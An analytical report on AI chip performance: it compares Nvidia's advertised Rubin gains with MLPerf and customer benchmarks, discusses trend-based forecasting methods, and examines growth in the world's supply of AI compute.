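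The DeepSeek R1 results follow a similar pattern, although real curves are less regular because operators divide the model among chips differently at each speed. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many at 200. The 5.4-fold gain is at 300, which Ibarra and colleagues describe as the last, barely viable point on the GB300's curve, and only Rubin can serve the model at 350.

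The Kimi K3 comparison shows the effect more strongly. Koparkar gives these details of the two runs:

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, total | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 101 | 60 |

Rubin's lead works out to 11 times per kilowatt and 28 times per chip. But the GB300 system was handling one request per chip and Rubin 32, so the GB300 was probably near the end of its curve. It was also serving each user slightly faster than Rubin. Nvidia's 30-fold figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro is also a maximum, and probably comes from a similar part of the curve.

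Nvidia's cost claim is harder to accept. Nvidia says Rubin cuts the cost per token by a factor of up to 35, a larger gain than it claims for throughput per megawatt. But Ibarra and colleagues find that Rubin's advantage is slightly smaller per dollar than per megawatt. They estimate that owning and running a Rubin chip costs $3.57 an hour, compared with $2.36 for a GB300 and $1.84 for a GB200. Nvidia may have taken its two maximum figures at different speeds.

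### Faster software on the same chips

CoreWeave's tenfold gain also includes about a year of software work, because its baseline is a GB200 running 2025 software. At 200 tokens per second per user, a token from Rubin costs a fifth as much as one from that baseline, but a third as much as one from a GB200 running July 2026 software. Software alone therefore made the GB200 about 1.7 times as productive at that speed.

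MLPerf provides a cleaner measurement, because companies submitted results for the same GB300 system six months apart. NVIDIA gives the throughput per chip:

| Model and test | First result (tokens per second) | Six months later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | ×2.77 |
| DeepSeek R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | ×1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | ×1.52 |
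| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | ×1.21 |

The server test requires timely replies, while the offline test lets the system process requests in large batches. Most of DeepSeek R1's improvement came from faster low-level programs, merging several of them into one, and balancing requests better between chips. Llama, an older model with a simpler structure, gained less, which suggests its software had less room to improve. By the following round, new software had improved performance by up to a further factor of 1.6.

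Software can also raise the maximum speed for a single user. A program called TileRT generated 340 tokens per second for one user on eight B200s, almost twice the best previous result from a GB300 rack in the same test. It runs the whole model as one continuous program, which removes the delays between thousands of small ones. But each group of eight chips can serve only one request at a time.

These gains complicate any comparison made at launch:

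measured gain = hardware gain × (software efficiency on the new chip ÷ software efficiency on the old chip)

Suppose a new chip's hardware is 2.5 times as fast as the old one's, and software for either chip starts at 60% of its eventual efficiency. At launch, the new chip is only 1.5 times as fast as a well-tuned old one. Comparing both chips' launch results gives the true hardware gain of 2.5, while comparing the new chip's mature result with the old chip's launch result gives 4.2. A buyer choosing between the chips today needs results from the same date, but a forecaster isolating the hardware gain should compare the chips at the same age.

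Rubin may gain less from later tuning than Blackwell did, because it can run Blackwell's low-level programs and so started with more mature software. But Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin's lead to widen, and the chip has features that software hardly uses yet. One stores each weight as a three-bit code that selects from a table of eight values shared by 512 weights. This would shrink the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 from about 1,490 GB in a common four-bit format to 1,090 GB, so the chip would read fewer bytes for each token. The effect on accuracy will depend on how well the tables fit each model.

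### Training

Training results vary much less, because nobody is waiting for individual tokens and engineers can aim for the shortest total time. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. In the v6.0 round of June 2026, GB300s were up to 1.6 times as fast as the same number of GB200s, according to Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. That slightly exceeds the 1.5-fold increase in peak FP4 performance. Nvidia also credits the GB300's larger memory and higher power limit.

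For the earlier step from Hopper to Blackwell, the same announcement cites customer reports. Thinking Machines Lab reported training and serving models twice as fast on the GB300 as on older GPUs, and Cohere reported training three times as fast on the GB200. Neither report includes a controlled comparison, and Cohere's gives no baseline, so they are weak evidence for a rate of progress.

The first Rubin training results arrived in November 2026 with v6.1. NVIDIA (2026) lists the gain per chip over a well-tuned GB300:

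| Benchmark | Chips | Rubin over GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 1,024 | ×2.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 64 | ×1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | ×1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 72 | ×1.5 |
| FLUX.1, image generation | 72 | ×1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, reinforcement learning | 64 | ×1.4 |
| DLRMv4, recommendations | 128 | ×1.4 |

Other companies' results support the top figure. Google needed 31.96 minutes on 256 GB300s, evidently for the same DeepSeek-V3 test, and Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* gives 16.12 minutes for 256 Rubin chips. CoreWeave found Rubin 2.7 times as fast as its own GB200 systems on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.9 times as fast on Llama 3.1 8B.

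Rubin's median gain over the GB300 is a factor of 1.5, well below any multiple Nvidia advertises. Its dense FP4 peak is 2.3 times the GB300's, and its FP8 peak is 3.5 times. Part of the shortfall probably comes from work that stays at 16 bits, where Rubin's peak is only 1.6 times as high. Communication between chips also takes time and doesn't speed up as much as arithmetic does.

The GB300 also had more time to benefit from tuning than Rubin did. Hardwareluxx reports that software changes alone raised training speed by 20 to 85% on Nvidia's chips and by about 20% on AMD's. Rubin's gain over the GB300 was smaller than that 85% on six of the seven benchmarks.

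Comparing different makers' chips by peak performance is riskier still. On DeepSeek-V3, 8,192 of Google's TPU v7 chips took 1.70 minutes and the same number of GB300s took 1.53 minutes, although the GB300's FP4 peak is more than three times the TPU's highest peak. This comparison understates the difference between the chips because coordination takes up much of such a short run. If the GB300 had scaled perfectly from its time on 1,024 chips, it would have needed only one minute on 8,192.

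MLPerf runs also last minutes, while frontier training lasts months and suffers hardware failures. The benchmark runs test computing speed and networking well, but they provide little information about how reliably a new generation of chips will run.

### The Inference Performance Index

A standard workload would make inference results easier to compare. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced one for Epoch AI, called the Inference Performance Index. It estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can handle at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request has 262,000 tokens of context already stored in the key-value cache, and the model processes about 1,000 new tokens. The estimate accounts for computing speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, the links between chips and support for shorter number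 formats.

The index expresses capacity in GB300-equivalents. A total is therefore built in the same way as a total in H100-equivalents:

capacity = sum over chip types of (number of chips × requests per chip ÷ requests per GB300)

With so much stored context, memory matters far more here than in a count of operations. The index gives very different results from peak performance for the last two steps between Nvidia's chips:

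| Per chip, except the last row | H200 to GB300 | GB300 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit peak | ×2.5 | ×3.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | ×1.7 | ×2.4 |
| Memory capacity | ×2.0 | ×1.0 |
| Inference Performance Index | ×8 | ×2.2 |
| Nvidia's highest claims, per megawatt | ×15 to ×50 | ×30 |

The GB300's large gain over the H200 comes from supporting four-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks, and from connecting 72 chips in a scale-up domain instead of eight. Rubin brings no similar change in arithmetic precision or domain size, and its memory capacity is the same as the GB300's, so its gain is close to the increase in memory bandwidth.

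Nvidia's claimed gains for the GB300 over Hopper vary with the test, as they do for Rubin. The largest, 50 times, was for low-latency work, according to TechBriefly's *nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for blackwell ultra in agentic ai push* (2026). Nvidia reported a gain of up to 40 times on DeepSeek R1 with fixed-length requests. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reported up to 20 times as many simultaneous agents per megawatt in one agent benchmark and up to 15 times the throughput in another.

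The index is calculated from specifications and doesn't account for software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half the modelled figure. If the error is similar for every chip, it affects estimates of growth rates less than estimates of absolute performance. But it may vary between chips, because Nvidia's software is more mature than most of its competitors'.

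Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to the world's stock of chips. Inference capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips explain most of the difference. They made up half of the 8-bit computing capacity but 73% of the inference capacity, so they provided 2.7 times as much inference per unit of 8-bit speed as all other chips.

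Epoch AI expects total capacity to grow more slowly. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the growth of the whole stock. Rubin's gain over the GB300 is also much smaller than the GB300's gain over the H200.

### From an advertised multiple to a forecast

For training, the best starting point is the ratio of dense peaks in the number format that will do most of the work:

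expected training gain per chip = ⅔ × (new dense peak ÷ old dense peak)

Nvidia initially claimed that Rubin would be 3.3 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra. Using dense FP4 figures for both lowers the ratio to 2.3, and the rule of taking two-thirds of that predicts a gain of 1.6 times, compared with a measured median of 1.5. For Rubin over the GB200, the rule predicts 2.3, and CoreWeave measured 1.9 and 2.7. Individual results ranged from about 55 to 85% of the ratio of peaks, so a forecast should allow for at least that much uncertainty. The rule is based only on Nvidia's chips, and it underestimates the gain from a refresh like the GB300, where memory and power rose along with peak performance.

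No fixed discount works for inference, because the gain between the same two chips can be a factor of 2 or 30. The ratio of memory bandwidth, which is 2.4 for Rubin over the GB300, is a better starting point for a forecast than any "up to" figure. The index gives 2.2. In the DeepSeek R1 results, Rubin produced twice as much per megawatt at ordinary speeds, and SemiAnalysis's figures imply that it uses about 1.4 times as much power per chip. Together these imply about 2.8 times the output per chip. When CoreWeave ran those tests, Nvidia was still quoting 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth for Rubin, which is 2.75 times the GB300's.

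Dividing the 2.4-fold gain per chip by the increase in power per chip gives an expected 1.7-fold gain per megawatt. Dividing the same 2.4 by the roughly 1.5-fold increase in hourly cost gives an expected 1.6-fold gain per dollar.

When a generation introduces a shorter number format or a larger scale-up domain, the bandwidth ratio gives only a minimum for the gain. It would have predicted a 1.7-fold gain from the H200 to the GB300, but the gain on the index was 8-fold. The ratio also shouldn't be used to compare chips from different makers. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) found in *AWS Challenger* that Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPUs match or beat the GB300 on cost per token in some tests, even though Trainium3 has only about a sixth of the GB300's peak FP4 performance.

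The large multiples do apply to traffic that needs speeds near the old chip's limit. If a fraction f of the old chips' time went to such traffic, the overall gain is:

overall gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) ÷ ordinary gain + f ÷ fast gain)

With f at one-fifth, an ordinary gain of 2 and a fast gain of 4, the overall gain is 2.2. Raising the fast gain to 30 increases the overall gain only to 2.5, because ordinary traffic still uses most of the hardware. The highest gains Nvidia advertises would therefore greatly increase total capacity only if most users wanted speeds that Blackwell can barely provide.

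## How well can past trends predict future chips?

Nvidia has given no speed for Feynman, and no maker has announced a chip for 2030, so forecasts of these chips have to extrapolate from past ones. Researchers have tested this method on dozens of technologies. Their results let a forecaster attach an error range to a trend, which chipmakers don't do with their roadmaps.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

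Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals, a pace he later put at two years. Forecasters now apply "Moore's law" to any technology whose cost falls by the same percentage every year:

cost after t years = cost now × e^(−r × t)

With r = 0.28, the cost falls by 24% a year, so a dollar buys 32% more performance each year. In this formula, cost depends only on time.

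Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane costs. It makes cost depend on how many units makers have built so far:

cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

B is the cost of the first unit. With w = 0.4, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 24%. The usual explanation is that makers learn by doing.

If cumulative production doubles every year, these two examples give identical forecasts. Wright's law is equivalent to Moore's law whenever production grows exponentially, with w = r ÷ g, where g is the growth rate of production on a logarithmic scale (0.69 for a yearly doubling). Their forecasts differ when that growth rate changes. If production growth slowed to a doubling every two years, Moore's law would still predict 32% more performance per dollar each year, but Wright's law would predict only 15%.

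Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these laws and four other formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They tested the formulas by hindcasting, which meant that for each past year they fitted each formula only to the earlier data and then forecast the later costs. They measured the error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs.

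In a comparison by Nagy and colleagues, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two performed similarly because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A formula that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws, so choosing the right law matters much less than knowing how erratic the technology is.

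A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. Averaging their forecasts therefore does little to reduce error.

AI chips could eventually help to show whether Moore's law or Wright's law predicts better, because their production has grown so fast since 2022. Under Wright's law, that growth should have made costs fall faster. Performance per dollar at launch prices has kept doubling about every 2.5 years, which slightly favours Moore's law. But Wright's law is about costs, and Nvidia sells a B200 for five or six times what it costs to make, so costs could have fallen faster than prices.

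### Putting an error range around a trend

The usual way to extend a trend is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past values. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, argue for a random walk with drift instead:

this year's log value = last year's log value + average yearly change + this year's noise

On a straight-line trend, an unusually good year is a temporary deviation, and the forecast soon returns to the line. A random walk instead treats the gain as permanent, so the next forecast starts from the latest value. The random walk suits chips well because a maker that has found a better design doesn't go back to the old one.

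Two errors build up over time. The yearly noise accumulates, and the average yearly change is itself uncertain because it comes from a limited number of past years. For a forecast h years ahead, based on m past years with yearly noise of size s, the variance of the error in the logarithm is about:

variance = s² × (h + h²/m)

The first term in brackets is the accumulated noise, and the second comes from error in estimating the average. The second term grows faster, and it equals the first when the forecast covers as long a period as the data.

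This example uses Rahman's growth rate of 36% a year for 16-bit performance and assumes s = 0.2 and m = 15. Four years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (4 + 16/15) = 0.20, so the standard deviation is 0.45. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.74, each way, which is a factor of e^0.74 = 2.1 above or below the central forecast.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Factor either way | 90% range | Factor with correlated noise |
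|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ×1.4 | 1.4 | ×1.0 to ×1.9 | 1.4 |
| 4 | ×3.4 | 2.1 | ×1.6 to ×7.2 | 2.6 |
| 8 | ×12 | 3.2 | ×3.7 to ×37 | 4.6 |

The last column includes Farmer and Lafond's correction for runs of good or bad years, which make errors accumulate faster. The correction depends on a parameter θ, which is zero if each year's noise is independent. The column uses θ = 0.63, which matched the errors they observed. Averaging separate estimates for each technology gave 0.25, which understated the errors.

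*How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* tested its forecasting method on 53 technologies, using more than 6,000 hindcasts that reached up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon about as its error formula predicts. Forecasts also improved when they used more years of past data, up to 16 years, the most that could be tested properly. At the longest horizons, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast, but there was no statistically significant bias at horizons of up to 11 years.

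The assumed noise of 0.2 is probably a little low. In Farmer and Lafond's data, yearly noise was 0.24 for the cost of transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers. Technologies that improve faster tend to be noisier, and the relationships they fitted imply noise of 0.22 to 0.25 for a technology improving 36% a year. With s = 0.25, the factor at eight years rises from 3.2 to 4.2 even without the correction.

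Estimates of yearly noise can change greatly when a single chip generation is added, as Nvidia's flagships show. The four steps in 16-bit peak performance from the V100 to Rubin were fairly regular and imply yearly noise of about 0.15. Including the earlier step from the P100 to the V100, which introduced tensor cores, raises it to about 0.56. At that level of noise, the four-year range would be a factor of about eight in either direction. Five steps are too few to show whether to expect another jump like that, so a forecaster has to make an engineering judgement.

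The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test that fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the actual counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the forecast's error range. The result is encouraging, but four years is a short test, and transistor counts have grown more steadily than processor speed.

The same review describes a 2021 study that compared forecasts from experts, Moore's law and Wright's law for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict that costs would fall more slowly than they did. Farmer and Lafond note that experts have also erred in the other direction, underestimating the cost of US nuclear power by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Because forecasts have missed in both directions, it isn't obvious whether a forecast for AI chips should be adjusted up or down.

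### The chip industry's shared roadmap

Starting in the 1990s, chipmakers, their suppliers and university researchers wrote a roadmap for the whole industry. It began as an American project and in 1998 became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which looked 15 years ahead. Over a thousand engineers and scientists contributed. Its forecasts are the best available test of whether experts with detailed technical knowledge can predict future chips more accurately than a simple extrapolation of past trends.

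The early editions underestimated how quickly circuit features would shrink. The American roadmap in the National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps* forecast features of 180 nanometres in 2001 and 120 in 2004. Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002) reports that the industry reached 130 in 2001. The 1994 roadmap scheduled a 30% reduction in feature size every three years, but manufacturers achieved it every two. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* likewise found that new processes tended to enter production ahead of the ITRS schedule.

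Progress later went from ahead of the forecast to behind it. The 2001 edition expected the spacing of the finest wires in processors (measured as half the distance from one wire to the next) to reach 45 nanometres in 2010 and 32 in 2013. It had reached 40 by 2010 but stayed there until 2013, according to Tech Design Forum's *Latest ITRS underlines slowdown in interconnect and IC scaling*. The 2013 edition adopted a slower three-year cycle from then on.

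The forecasts for clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, went much further wrong. Before 2001, clock speeds had doubled about every two years. The 2001 roadmap expected slower growth:

| Year | Doubling every two years from 2001 (GHz) | 2001 roadmap (GHz) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2007 | 13 | 6.7 |
| 2010 | 38 | 11.5 |
| 2016 | 305 | 28.8 |

Typical processor speeds levelled off at about 3.5 GHz from around 2004, so the roadmap's forecasts were too high by a factor of about three for 2010 and eight for 2016. Extending the old trend would have been far less accurate. With s = 0.2 and the correction for correlated noise, its 90% range for 2010 would have been about 7 to 200 GHz, well above the actual speed. The engineers had information that the trend did not reflect, but they still underestimated how abruptly growth would stop.

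The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was slow to lower its forecasts for chip speed. Kahng's *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013) recounts that the expected long-run growth was 17% a year in 2001, 8% in 2007 and 4% from 2013. Speeds were already visibly flattening by 2007, but the roadmap's contributors avoided a forecast of zero growth because they felt it would stall the innovation in devices and circuits that other products needed.

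The ITRS is hard to score as a forecast because its figures were also targets for suppliers. It marked requirements with no known solution as "red bricks". Company roadmaps have the same ambiguity. Rubin's figure of 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, for example, was partly a demand on memory makers.

### How one component can stop a trend

Kahng's 2002 overview explains that each doubling of clock speed came from transistors that switched 1.4 times as fast and a design that did 1.4 times less work per clock cycle. Designers can reduce the work per cycle by splitting a calculation into shorter steps, but only until the overhead of passing results between steps takes up most of the cycle. By 2001, processors were close to that limit, so the roadmap lowered its growth rate for clock speed.

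Past roadmaps were too optimistic about how far voltage would fall. As transistors shrank, engineers had also lowered the voltage, so power per square millimetre stayed about constant even as clocks sped up, a pattern called Dennard scaling. But transistors designed for a very low voltage leak current when they are switched off, and the leakage eventually cancels the saving. The 2001 edition of *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* expected processors to run at 0.4 volts by 2016, but today's still need about 0.7. They therefore use about three times as much energy per switch as they would at 0.4 volts, which left too little power for faster clocks. The roadmap's 2013 edition says that minimising power had replaced performance as the main goal of chip design. Transistor counts were doubling with each generation, while the heat that a package could affordably remove had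 hardly changed.

More generally, when performance is the product of several factors, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale is the sum of their growth rates:

growth in performance = growth in factor 1 + growth in factor 2 + …

Performance can grow steadily even as one source of that growth is running out. From the H100 to the B200, peak performance in the shortest number format grew 2.2-fold a year. Without the move from eight bits to four, it would have grown about 1.6-fold a year, and without the second die as well, only about 1.1-fold. Extrapolating the 2.2-fold rate assumes that Nvidia can halve the bits and double the silicon again every two years.

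Computing kept improving after clock speeds stalled, because designers used the extra transistors to do more operations at once, an approach that accelerators take to an extreme. Since designers can replace one source of progress with another, a broad measure such as operations per dollar is safer to extrapolate than a single feature such as clock speed or number of bits. However, the broad trend gives little idea of what future chips will be like.

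### Forecasts of AI hardware, scored

Jensen Huang has described a trend, which others named Huang's law, in which GPUs become 25 times as fast every five years. Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 and found this claim strongly overstated for that period. Among Nvidia's later flagships, from the A100 to Rubin, peak performance in each chip's shortest number format grew 26-fold per five years, close to Huang's figure. Performance at 16 bits grew only eightfold per five years, so these chips fit Huang's law only if lower precision counts as progress.

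In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra assumed that price-performance would be doubling about every 2.5 years around 2025, faster than the three to four years she saw between 2008 and 2018. Her assumption closely matches the doubling time of 2.5 to 2.6 years implied by launch prices. Weighting chips by what buyers spent on them gives a doubling time of 1.7 years, so she was too cautious on that measure.

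In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu modelled GPU speed as a function of transistor size and the number of cores. They expected progress to stop between 2027 and 2035, when transistors could shrink no further, with speed peaking at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second at 32-bit precision. It is too early to check the date, but TSMC's plans for denser processes in 2028 and 2029 make the early end of that range unlikely. The small gains TSMC promises from those processes are still consistent with a slowdown.

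The model's ceiling has been of little use for AI, whether or not it holds for 32-bit speed. The A100's general-purpose circuits are well below it at 32 bits, but Rubin's tensor cores perform 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, four times the upper end of the predicted range. The model described the physical limits of general-purpose circuits, and AI developers moved to tensor cores. The energy limit for all CMOS circuits is further away, but it also depends on the number format.

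The most detailed forecast is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. *Compute Forecast* splits growth in the world's AI computing capacity into chip efficiency, which it projects to rise 1.35-fold a year, and chip production, which it projects to rise 1.65-fold a year. It defines efficiency as performance per unit of die area, so a chip with twice the silicon counts as more production.

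| | Dean's forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin's 16-bit peak (trillion/s) | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Rubin over B200, peak × bits | ×2.4 | ×3.5 |
| … from die area | ×1.2 | ×1.0 |
| … from the new process | ×1.7 | ×1.6 (transistor density) |
| … from everything else | ×1.1 | ×2.2 |
| Efficiency per year, H100 to Rubin | ×1.35 | ×1.21 at 16 bits, ×1.48 by peak × bits |
| World capacity, growth per year | ×2.25 | ×2.6 |

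The forecast for the manufacturing process was nearly right, but Dean did not foresee the decision to widen the tensor cores only for short number formats. This made Rubin a third slower than forecast at 16 bits and much faster at eight and four. Dean's yearly efficiency rate of 1.35, taken from Epoch AI's historical trend, lies between the two outcomes. If that trend was Rahman's, it describes whole chips, which had also gained from larger dies. Applying it to each square millimetre would then be too optimistic, as the 16-bit result suggests.

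Dean's production forecast is harder to assess because Epoch AI's figure of 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit capacity in the year to mid-2026 combines production and efficiency. If efficiency had risen at Dean's rate, the total silicon in use would have grown about 1.9-fold. But Blackwell, which dominated Nvidia's sales that year, came two years after the H100 and has only about 1.3 times its 8-bit speed per unit of area. So production probably grew considerably faster than the forecast 1.65-fold, and Dean's total was too low mainly for that reason. The forecast was still good for its first year, with growth off by about 15%. The harder test is the forecast jump from 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 100 million a year later.

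### Roadmap or trend?

Dean's forecast can also be compared directly with a roadmap, because Nvidia had announced Rubin's speed a month earlier. Nvidia's figure for the rack worked out at 16,700 trillion 8-bit operations per second per package, within 5% of the final 17,500 trillion. If Rubin had run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, as Blackwell does, Dean's forecast would have implied 12,000 trillion, 31% below the final figure. Designers have already settled a chip's architecture about a year and a half before it ships, so a trend can't predict its speed as accurately as they can.

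The advantage shrinks quickly with distance:

| Years until shipment | What a roadmap usually contains | Trend's 90% range (s = 0.2) | Better guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full specification, with compute more reliable than memory or links | factor of 1.4 | roadmap |
| 2 | speed and configuration, but the number of dies can change | factor of 1.6 | roadmap, with alternatives |
| 4 | a name, and perhaps a process | factor of 2.1 | trend, adjusted for known parts |
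| 8 | nothing | factor of 3.2 | trend |

Roadmaps include details that can't be inferred from past chips, such as which number formats the designers favour and how many chips each rack will connect. Trends reflect the average effect of everything that makers don't announce, including disappointments, delays and unexpected inventions, and they don't depend on what a company wants investors to believe. Nvidia and AMD have kept their dates very well, but that record is weak evidence about chips they haven't yet designed. Farmer and Lafond recommend using statistical forecasts alongside expert opinion.

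When both sources give a figure for the same chip, a forecaster can average their logarithms, giving more weight to the more reliable one:

weight on the roadmap = trend variance ÷ (trend variance + roadmap variance)

In the example above, the trend's standard deviation is 0.21 one year ahead. If the roadmap's standard deviation is 0.1, or about 10%, the roadmap gets four-fifths of the weight. The roadmap's standard deviation can be much larger for chips further away. For example, Huawei raised the promised FP4 speed of its Ascend 970, due in 2028, by 75% in a single revision in 2026. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for such a figure and 0.45 for the trend at four years, the roadmap would get a little less than half the weight.

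When the uncertainty is about a single decision, it is better to forecast each outcome and estimate its probability than to average them. Rubin Ultra will perform about 35,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second if it has four dies, or about 17,500 trillion if it has two. The average of these figures would not match either version.

The trend can give a range for Feynman's performance, which the roadmap can then narrow. If Feynman reaches customers in volume in early 2029, 2.5 years after Rubin, growth of 36% a year from Rubin's 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second would give 8,600 trillion, with a 90% range of 4,900 to 15,100 trillion. A second estimate uses transistor counts. Nvidia's last three generations all performed about 12 trillion 16-bit operations per second for every billion transistors, and TSMC's A16 process, if Nvidia uses it, fits a little under 25% more transistors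 in the same area. At that density and performance per transistor, two dies of today's size would give about 5,000 trillion operations per second, and four would give about 10,000 trillion.

The two-die estimate is at the very bottom of the trend's range. To stay on the trend, Feynman would need much more silicon, probably through the die stacking that Nvidia has announced, or wider 16-bit tensor cores. The number of dies is therefore the most useful thing to learn about Feynman. A delay matters less. If speed grows 36% a year, a six-month delay reduces the speed expected on a given date by about 15%, while halving the number of dies reduces it by 50%.

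## How do new generations translate into the total supply of AI compute?

The computing power that chipmakers add to the world's stock is the product of two quantities:

compute added = number of chips sold × average performance per chip

Growth in the number of chips sold multiplies with growth in average chip speed. If makers sell 1.5 times as many chips as a year earlier and the average chip is twice as fast, they add three times as much compute as they did that year. A new generation raises the average speed only as fast as it replaces older chips in makers' sales.

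In January 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of sales by chip type and quarter for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. From the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, their combined quarterly sales rose 1.2-fold, from 2.25 million chips to 2.70 million. The total compute of the chips sold rose 2.9-fold, from 1.36 million H100-equivalents (H100e) to 3.89 million. The average chip was therefore 2.4 times as fast, and better chips account for more than four-fifths of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale.

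That year was unusual because Blackwell was replacing Hopper. The same data for Nvidia alone show how much the split changes from year to year:

| Year to the third quarter of | Chips sold | Performance per chip | Compute sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (H100 replacing A100) | ×1.8 | ×2.6 | ×4.6 |
| 2024 (no new generation) | ×2.7 | ×0.9 | ×2.4 |
| 2025 (Blackwell replacing Hopper) | ×0.97 | ×2.9 | ×2.9 |

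Performance per chip fell in 2024 because a quarter of the chips Nvidia sold by the end of that period were H20s, the weakened version for China. Over the last two years in the table, the number of chips and their average performance each grew about 1.6-fold a year.

Counting chips also understates the growth in manufacturing. Nvidia sold 3% fewer packages in 2025 but about 80% more processor dies, because Blackwell packages have two instead of one.

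Google's TPUs are a recent case in which volume mattered more than performance per chip. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, and their total compute doubled to 2 million H100e. Performance per chip therefore rose 1.2-fold, and volume accounts for about 70% of the growth. The average was 2.5 H100e per chip, slightly more than the TPU v7's 2.3, so some of the chips were probably newer. CRN reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i that quarter, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that v7 shipments were still increasing. One quarter is a poor basis for a trend, since 65% growth every quarter would mean more than sevenfold growth in a year.

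All of these figures are estimates. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides revenue by estimated prices. Its model gave 2.54 million Blackwell packages through October 2025, 15% below the 3 million Nvidia disclosed. The estimates for other makers are weaker. In March 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. The sums above use the older figure, but leaving Amazon out barely changes the growth in compute. In another revision, Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36% but its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, because it now assumes Google switched to newer models sooner.

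### Is growth slowing?

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. The January estimate was 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

The two estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods. In January, Epoch AI fitted a single line to all sales since 2022, so the surge of 2023 raised the average. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages about 3.3-fold a year. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean growth slowed from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold during 2026.

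The January figure may also have been raised by the addition of Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips enter the totals all at once because their data begin only in 2024. Epoch AI considers the effect minor and says these makers accounted for less than 10% of production at the time. In its own table, however, they account for about 25% of the compute sold in the first quarter of 2024.

Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations. A lull is easy to mistake for a change in the trend. For example, if the number of chips sold grows 1.6-fold every year, and every second year a new generation is 2.6 times as fast as the one it replaces, compute sold grows 4.2-fold in one year and 1.6-fold in the next, although the average stays at about 2.6-fold a year.

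Nvidia's sales were in the slower part of this cycle for much of 2026. The B300 is no faster than the B200 at 8-bit precision, so after Blackwell displaced Hopper and until Rubin began shipping in August, Nvidia could add more compute only by selling more chips.

The lull is probably ending. Rubin's first $20 billion of revenue would represent about 185,000 chips at Morgan Stanley's estimated price for a whole rack, or 365,000 at its estimated price for a single chip. That is 1.6 to 3.2 million H100e, compared with 2.4 million for everything Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025. Growth could therefore look very fast for several quarters, but like the lull, this would be a poor guide to the long run.

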